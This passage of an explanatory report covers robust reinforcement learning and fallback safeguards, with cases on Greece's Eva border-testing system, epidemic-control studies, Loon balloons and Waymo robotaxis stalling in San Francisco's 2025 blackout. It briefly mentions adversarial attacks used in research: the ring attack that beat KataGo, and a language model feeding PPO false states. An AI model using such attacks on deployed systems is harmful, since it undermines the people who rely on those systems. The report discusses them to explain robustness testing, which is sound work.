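Improving the policy for one model can make it worse for another, so RFPG keeps the policy with the best worst case it has found so far. The models share many of their rules, and RFPG stores the shared parts once. This lets it find the model where a policy does worst without testing each model separately.

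Galesloot and colleagues tested RFPG on six sets of 81 to about 131,000 models. They compared it with four simpler methods, each trained on ten randomly chosen models because the full sets were too large for these methods. On the three largest sets, the best of the simpler methods reached 64% to 81% of RFPG's worst-case performance. On two of the smaller sets, one of the simpler methods did 7% to 10% better than RFPG.

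RFPG had an advantage because it could use every model. When the researchers limited it to the same ten models as its competitors, its lead over the best competitor shrank to about three percentage points on two of the three largest sets, but remained large on the set with 131,000 models. On that set, training on a randomly chosen model at each round, as in domain randomisation, also gave much worse and less stable results than training on the worst-case model. On a set of 140 models, random choice worked almost as well.

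These policies can be somewhat less cautious than those computed under rectangularity because the true model stays the same throughout a run. They can therefore learn from early observations which model applies, but the guarantee doesn't automatically cover a change during the run. A designer could include such changes by treating each combination of variant and start week as a separate model. Five possible variants that could each arrive in any of 52 weeks would give 260 models. That is well within the range RFPG can handle, although adding the date to the state would make each model larger.

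### Testing robust methods

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with more than 60 simulated tasks, most of them for robots. It can disturb the agent's observations and rewards, the actions it carries out, or the environment. The disturbance may be random noise, an attack designed to lower performance, or a change to the robot or its surroundings.

The researchers used it to test ten methods:

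| Methods | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and SAC, standard methods | Noise in observations or actions | Rewards fell quickly as the noise grew, especially if it appeared only after training |
| OMPO, a robust method | Gravity and wind, or the robot's body shape | Rewards were significantly lower than in fixed conditions |
| RSC, ATLA and DBC, robust methods | Position and appearance of doors and objects | RSC was more robust than the other two |
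| CRPO and PCRPO, methods with safety constraints | Noise in actions or in the safety costs the agent observed | CRPO fell quickly, while PCRPO did better with the noise than without it |
| MAPPO and IPPO, methods for several agents | Noise in observations, actions or rewards | Both fell |

Some of these changes were large. In one task, gravity rose and fell between normal Earth gravity and twice that. In another test, a language model received the robot's state and reward and returned a false state for PPO to act on. The false states lowered PPO's rewards more than random noise from the same range did. The paper presents the results as learning curves, which show the direction of the effects more clearly than their size.

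The tests reveal weaknesses, but they don't show how much robust training helps against an unforeseen change. The robust methods encountered the disturbances during training as well as testing, and the standard methods faced different tasks. Most results also come from only three training runs.

### Safeguards outside the policy

An action limit blocks certain actions even if the policy recommends them. For example, Komorowski and colleagues restricted the AI Clinician to doses that doctors gave fairly often. Such a limit can prevent extreme decisions even when no one has identified what changed.

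A limit on a policy's actions can also block the right response. Kompella and colleagues simulated a town whose government can change restrictions by only one stage per day, on a five-stage scale. Going from the loosest stage to the strictest takes three days longer than a single jump would. If infections keep growing by 20% a day, they multiply by about 1.7 in those three days. Limits may also cover only the failure that designers already know about. When researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, a new adversary beat it with the ring attack.

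A policy can also leave unfamiliar decisions to the fallback. This works case by case, so nobody has to establish first that the rules have changed. But it doesn't help when familiar actions have new effects in familiar situations, as with the jammed door. It also requires a safe way to wait. A system that advises doctors can withhold its advice, but a robot that stops mid-step may fall over.

#### When does handover work?

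The switching policy in the 20-week example is a simple handover. Action A stands for the learned policy, action B for the fallback, and a payoff of 0 for the alarm. The worst case is 115 because the switching policy loses only one week before it returns to B. If the alarm came five weeks later, the worst case would be 85. For handover to work, the alarm must therefore come while most of the loss can still be avoided.

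Real alarms are often slower. Suppose a learned policy succeeds in 90% of episodes before a change and 80% afterwards, while the fallback always succeeds in 85%. If one false alarm is allowed per 10,000 episodes, the earlier delay rule gives a detection delay of about 207 episodes. Over that period, the learned policy causes about ten more failures than the fallback would have. If the new conditions last only 100 episodes, the alarm will usually come too late to help. With Nguyen and Huynh's readiness certificates, a system can avoid this wait by choosing the fallback before a task begins, provided that a probe has already found the fault.

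The fallback also has to suit the new conditions. If the same change reduces its success rate from 85% to 75%, switching to it makes the results worse. The fixed cycle of lockdowns that Beregi and Parag tested would be a reasonable fallback if case reports were long delayed, because it doesn't use them. It might fail against a faster-spreading variant, because its timing suits a particular disease.

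A person who serves as the fallback needs enough time and information to decide. Suppose a hospital's policy makes 400 decisions a day and passes 5% of them to doctors. At 15 minutes each, those 20 decisions take five hours. If a change in the patients makes half the cases unfamiliar, the doctors receive 200 decisions, which would take 50 hours. A shock tends to affect many cases at once, so staffing based on an average day is likely to be inadequate when the fallback matters most. The person taking over may also have only the same misleading data as the policy. For example, an official who takes over from the city's policy after people have switched to home tests will underestimate infections too.

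### Can anyone prepare for the unforeseen?

Worst-case design can protect against some changes that nobody has thought of, because an uncertainty set can describe effects without listing their causes. For example, the designer of a lockdown policy could plan for any transmission rate up to a chosen limit. This plan would cover a new variant, waning immunity or an unforeseen cause, as long as transmission stays within the limit and lockdowns still work.

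This works well for changes in transmission, but the set doesn't cover changes such as home testing, which alters the observations without altering transmission. A designer could add more possibilities, such as different observation rules and different effects of lockdown, but the set can become too large to be useful. For example, if A and B could each lose up to 100 under some shock, their worst cases would be the same and the worst-case rule could not choose between them. Robust planning also can't provide a better action if a disease spreads too fast for even the strictest lockdown to contain.

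Designers therefore have to leave some possibilities out, but they don't always need precise limits. They can gradually enlarge the set of possibilities and see when the recommended action changes. In the original choice between A and B, it changes when the highest plausible probability of a shock reaches one third. A designer who is confident that the probability is below 20% can choose A without a more exact estimate, while one who can't rule out 50% has a reason to choose B.

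## What have policies in real use shown?

When Greece reopened its borders in the summer of 2020, infections might surge in any country its tourists came from, many infected travellers had no symptoms, and Greece had enough tests for only about one arriving household in six. From 6 August until around the end of October, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe Eva in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* as the first fully algorithmic reinforcement-learning system for targeted COVID-19 screening.

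Eva faced both partial observability and non-stationarity. The share of travellers infected in each group was hidden and could rise quickly. Eva got information about a group only by testing some of its members, so each day's choices determined what data it would have later. Testing a tourist in Athens doesn't change the infection rate in Madrid, so the researchers could treat the task as a simpler bandit problem, with no long chain of consequences to plan for.

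### How did Eva choose whom to test?

Every household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and the age group and gender of the person who completed it. The designers left out details such as occupation, which might have helped, because they considered them too invasive. Travellers whom Eva selected gave a sample on arrival, then isolated for the 24 to 48 hours the laboratories needed.

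#### Sorting travellers into types

Eva gave all travellers of the same type the same estimated prevalence. At first each country was one type. Once a week, Eva used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the few features that clearly improve a prediction, to find groups in the latest results that tested positive more often than the rest of their country. If a region stood out, it became its own type.

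The search covered about 170 countries and 17,000 cities, as well as age and gender, but never found that age or gender added anything. Bastani and colleagues think this was because only one member of each household filled in the form, so the ages and genders of the others were not recorded.

#### Estimating a rate of two in a thousand

Eva used a sliding window, like the one in the earlier calculation for a city's tests. It discarded results more than 16 days old, which left 14 days' worth because tests from the latest two days were still at the laboratories. The researchers chose the window's length after talking to epidemiologists and consulting statistical work on rates that change abruptly.

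Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so a type with 100 recent tests would usually have no positives at all. A single positive would raise the simple estimate of prevalence, positives divided by tests, to 1%, five times the average. For 1 September, the researchers found that this estimate had a larger average squared error than assuming zero prevalence everywhere.

Eva therefore combined each type's results with those of similar types, a method called empirical Bayes. It fitted a beta distribution, with parameters α and β, to the prevalence of all types in the same travel category. The estimate for one type was then

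(α + positives) / (α + β + tests)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 499, so the starting estimate is 0.2%. A type with one positive in 50 tests gets an estimate of 0.36% instead of 2%. A type with 100 positives in 5,000 tests gets 1.84%, because it has enough data of its own. The drawback is that a rarely tested type with a true prevalence of 2% will look almost ordinary until Eva tests more of its travellers.

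#### Testing types that may be worse than they look

A greedy system would use every test on the types with the highest estimates. After a few days it would have no recent results for types with moderate estimates, so it could miss a surge in any of them. Bastani and colleagues call this a blind spot.

To avoid it, Eva ranked types by an index that takes account of uncertainty as well as estimated prevalence. In a made-up example, type X has a known prevalence of 0.5%. Type Y is equally likely to be at 0.1% or 0.7%, so its average is only 0.4%. Suppose that one test of Y would reveal its true rate, and that each later test counts for 90% as much as the one before. Always testing X is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 units. Testing Y once and then choosing the better type is worth

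0.4 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 5.8

so Eva should test Y first, although X has the higher estimate. A type with a known prevalence would need a rate of about 0.65% to be as attractive as Y. Eva's real index follows the same logic with beta distributions in place of two possible rates.

Eva allocated more than 5,000 tests each day before seeing any of their results. Without an adjustment, the type with the highest index would have stayed on top all day and received test after test. Eva therefore updated the distribution after each allocation as if the expected result had already arrived, adding the estimated prevalence to α and one minus that prevalence to β. This leaves the estimate unchanged but reduces its uncertainty. With α = 1 and β = 499, allocating 500 tests keeps the estimate at 0.2% and cuts its standard deviation from about 0.20 to 0.14 percentage points. The type's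 index falls as a result, so other types also receive tests. Eva treated tests still at the laboratories in the same way.

The researchers also made Eva's estimates less certain than its data implied, in case a rate had changed since the latest results. They tuned this so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests every 14 days, which they judged roughly enough to tell a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. This is only a modest safeguard, since 500 tests find two or more infections about 71% of the time at 0.5% prevalence and about 9% of the time at 0.1%.

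Once the system had settled, about 40% of its tests went to travellers whom a greedy rule would not have tested. Each of these tests left a traveller with a higher estimated risk untested, and the average estimated prevalence among tested travellers was about 20% lower than under a greedy rule.

### How many infections did Eva find?

The table shows how many infections Eva found for each one that another rule would have found with the same number of tests. The last three rules test travellers in proportion to a public statistic for their country of origin:

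| Alternative rule | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Reported cases per person | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Reported deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Share of tests that are positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Random testing was Greece's original plan, and it would have needed 85% more tests to match Eva in peak season. Eva's October lead over testing based on public statistics is uncertain, since each difference is only about as large as its margin of error. The peak-season differences are two to three times their margins of error.

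Targeting matters most when tests are scarce. Greece tested about 18% of travellers in peak season and about 31% in October. If it had tested everyone, all the rules would have found the same infections. Random testing in peak season would have found about 18% of infected travellers. Eva probably found about a third, and the rest entered the country undetected.

#### Why did public statistics do so badly?

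Bastani and colleagues tried to predict from public data which countries had a prevalence above 0.5% among their travellers. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen high-risk example above a randomly chosen low-risk one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Four models that used different combinations of cases, deaths and testing data scored between 0.504 and 0.523. A fifth, which could also learn a separate adjustment for each country, scored 0.622.

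The models were scored against Eva's own estimates, which were noisy, so even the true prevalence would not have scored 1. But the fifth model was scored against the same noisy estimates and did better. This suggests that the same reported figures meant different things in different countries, as they would if countries tested different people and detected different shares of infections. Each country would then have had its own observation rule, in the sense used for the city.

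Public data were also late. Reported cases most often lagged prevalence among travellers by about nine days, though the lag was nearer one day for some countries and 16 for others. Travellers also differed from the population of their home country, and those from Germany, for example, were younger than German adults in general. Some daily figures were also unusable. In the months before Eva's launch, 51% of those for tests performed were undefined, and Spain once reported a large negative number of deaths to correct its earlier counts.

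#### How did the researchers estimate what other rules would have found?

Nobody ran the other rules, so Bastani and colleagues used importance weighting. For each type and day, they calculated

infections Eva found × (share the other rule would test / share Eva tested)

and added up the results. Suppose Eva tests 60% of the travellers from one country and finds six infections, then tests 5% of those from another and finds one. A random rule that tests 17% of everyone would have found about 6 × 17/60 = 1.7 in the first country and 1 × 17/5 = 3.4 in the second, or 5.1 in total. Eva found seven.

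This method gave doubtful results for sepsis treatment, but the conditions here suit it much better. Eva picked travellers at random within each type, so the researchers could work out each traveller's chance of being tested. Border staff tested only 0.6% of arrivals at their own discretion, and the researchers left those out. Eva's exploratory tests also helped, because the method can't evaluate a rule that tests types of traveller for which Eva has no results.

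The example also shows that a single infection can change the method's estimates a lot. If the one infection in the second country had gone unnoticed, the estimate for random testing would have fallen from 5.1 to 1.7. To limit such swings, the researchers dropped the 2.5% of cases with the largest weights from both sides of the comparison. This probably favours Eva slightly, because in these cases the other rule would have tested far more people than Eva did. Other choices favoured the alternatives. The researchers let the rules based on public statistics use cleaned-up data that were not available at the time, and they assumed that each rule came with Eva's own decisions about which countries needed extra restrictions.

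None of the four alternatives learns from border tests. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, attribute Eva's advantage over the public statistics entirely to learning from recent results. That is plausible, but a simpler learning system might have done as well. The comparison includes no greedy version of Eva, so it doesn't show whether exploration had a net benefit. It also can't show how many infections or deaths Eva prevented within Greece, because that would require knowing how the epidemic would have spread without Eva.

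#### Decisions that people kept

Eva's estimates also helped officials decide which countries to put on a grey list, whose travellers had to show a negative test before arrival. Eva only suggested candidates, and the government's COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office made the decisions, partly because officials could not easily state in advance how they would weigh infections against lost tourism.

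One week after a country joined the list, prevalence among its travellers was 44% lower and arrivals were 39% lower than the researchers' models predicted without the listing. Together, these imply about two thirds fewer infected arrivals. The researchers estimate that listing countries nine days earlier than public data would have allowed kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught at the border. This estimate is less certain than those for testing because it relies on models to predict both prevalence and travel.

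Listing a country also made Eva's older results for it misleading, because travellers who arrived after the listing had already tested negative. When Greece listed Sweden, Belgium and Spain on the same day in August, the share of exploratory tests rose sharply for a time while Eva learned about the new mix of travellers.

### Do lockdown policies have comparable evidence?

Policies that choose lockdowns have no record comparable to Eva's. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviewed 13 peer-reviewed studies that used deep reinforcement learning to choose restrictions such as lockdowns and school closures. All 13 tested their policies in simulation. The policies generally beat fixed rules or historical decisions, but the review found that the studies' analysis of uncertainty and robustness was limited. It recommends testing the policies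 prospectively before real use.

Eleven of the 13 studies reported some sensitivity analysis, but several of these analyses checked the epidemic model and not the policy, for example by varying the starting values used to fit the model to data. Others changed a setting between runs. Libin and colleagues, for example, tested their school-closure policies with each case infecting 1.8 or 2.4 others on average. These tests show whether the method works for a faster disease, but not what happens to a policy if the disease speeds up partway through a run.

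Most of the studies also gave the policy the true numbers of infected and recovered people. The main exception is Kompella and colleagues' simulated town, where the policy saw only test results and hospital numbers. Five studies let the policy use past data, and two of them compared different lengths of history. Even in a simulator, a longer history evidently isn't always better. Guo and colleagues got better results with 20 days than with 5 or 40, and Ohi and colleagues got the best results with 30.

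The review left out resource allocation, so it doesn't cover Eva. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) includes Eva in its survey of 19 papers, along with work on distributing vaccines, ventilators and protective equipment. According to the survey, agents in this field typically learn from a simulated epidemic.

*On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that accounts for hidden variables more explicitly. Its only observation is the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care in England, from which it keeps a running estimate of the rest of the epidemic, including how many people are infected and how fast the virus spreads. Every ten days, it simulates possible futures from that estimate and picks one of four levels of restrictions. Over 300 days,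 its decisions put far less strain on intensive care than the government's actual decisions did.

However, this comparison requires patient numbers that never occurred, because different restrictions would have led to a different epidemic. Iannucci and colleagues generated those numbers with their own epidemic model, fitted to the full historical record. If the model misestimates the effect of a lockdown, the same error affects both the controller and its evaluation. Eva's evaluation only had to reweight results from travellers whom Greece had tested, so it needed no model of how the virus spreads.

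Better research design can't easily remove the difference between the two problems. Eva made thousands of small decisions a day, received the results within two days, and could select some travellers for testing at random without much harm. A government makes a few large decisions about lockdowns, sees their effects weeks later, and can't assign them at random.

### A controller for balloons

Researchers can sometimes compare a learned policy with its predecessor in the real world, as Bellemare and colleagues did in 2020 with balloons that the company Loon used to provide internet access. A Loon balloon drifts with the wind and steers by rising or sinking into a layer of air moving in a useful direction. It can measure the wind only along its own path, so most of the winds it might use are hidden.

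Loon's balloon policy took as input wind forecasts corrected by the balloon's own measurements, and the uncertainty of the estimate at each height. These inputs served as an approximate belief about the winds. Researchers trained the policy in simulation, varying the winds at random so that it would learn to cope with wrong forecasts. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean, it outperformed Loon's previous controller.

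Both controllers flew real balloons, so the comparison doesn't depend on reweighting old records or on a simulator. It shows that a policy trained in simulation can act well in largely unseen conditions. But forecasters have measured wind for decades, and the researchers could include its variability in training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about shocks that nobody has put into the simulator.

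### What did a power cut do to robotaxis?

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark junctions, some in the middle, so that other cars had to swerve around them.

Waymo's service combines learned policies with rules for particular situations, remote staff who answer questions from the cars, and managers who decide whether the fleet should operate. The published accounts of the trouble point mainly to the way the cars relied on people, and they don't identify a learned policy as the cause.

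According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day during a large power cut. A car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution Waymo introduced early in its deployment. These checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

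Fuller figures came out at a city hearing in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reported 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered that area between noon and 11 p.m., so many of them must have stopped more than once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but did not say at the hearing how many cars each assistant covers.

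#### Why a backlog can appear suddenly

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 800 cars each reach six dark junctions an hour, and the staff on duty can answer 600 requests an hour. If cars ask for help at 10% of the junctions, they make 480 requests an hour and the staff can keep up. If they ask at 15%, they make 720, and cars start to queue. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue stops growing at about 133 cars, each of which waits about 13 minutes. At 30%, the queue grows to about 467 cars, and each waits about 47 minutes.

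Each car's request may be sensible, but the requests cause harm because they arrive together, after one outside event has affected every car. The doctors in the earlier fallback example face the same difficulty when they suddenly receive half of the hospital's decisions.

Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. The city's emergency managers called it 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo also decided late to withdraw its fleet. It told the hearing that it had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

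#### Is stopping a safe fallback?

Stopping to ask at a faulty light is a cautious choice for a single car, but it can do serious harm when hundreds of cars do it. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually, and reported that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo had earlier told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

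In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the jams expose a gap in the industry's standard for automated driving. Under the standard, a highly automated car that can't continue should reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as such a condition. He distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches that condition from one that pauses while it waits for remote help.

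#### Telling the cars about the outage

The extent of the power outage was also a hidden variable for any car that could see only its own junction. A dark traffic light looks much the same whether one signal has failed or a third of the city has lost power, but the best response may differ. A short wait for advice causes little delay when one signal is out, but adds to a city-wide jam in a large outage.

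Waymo's update lets the company tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and the cars then cross dark junctions without asking for help, as its director of product management explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should reduce the backlog in a similar power cut. It also removes a human check that Waymo had thought worth having in these conditions, and the company's account includes no figures on how safely the cars cross without it.

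The update is less useful in other emergencies, such as an earthquake or a flood, which could produce many requests for reasons unrelated to traffic lights. Messages to the fleet also need a working connection, and the December power cut disrupted mobile networks too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that loses contact would have to rely on the instructions it already has.
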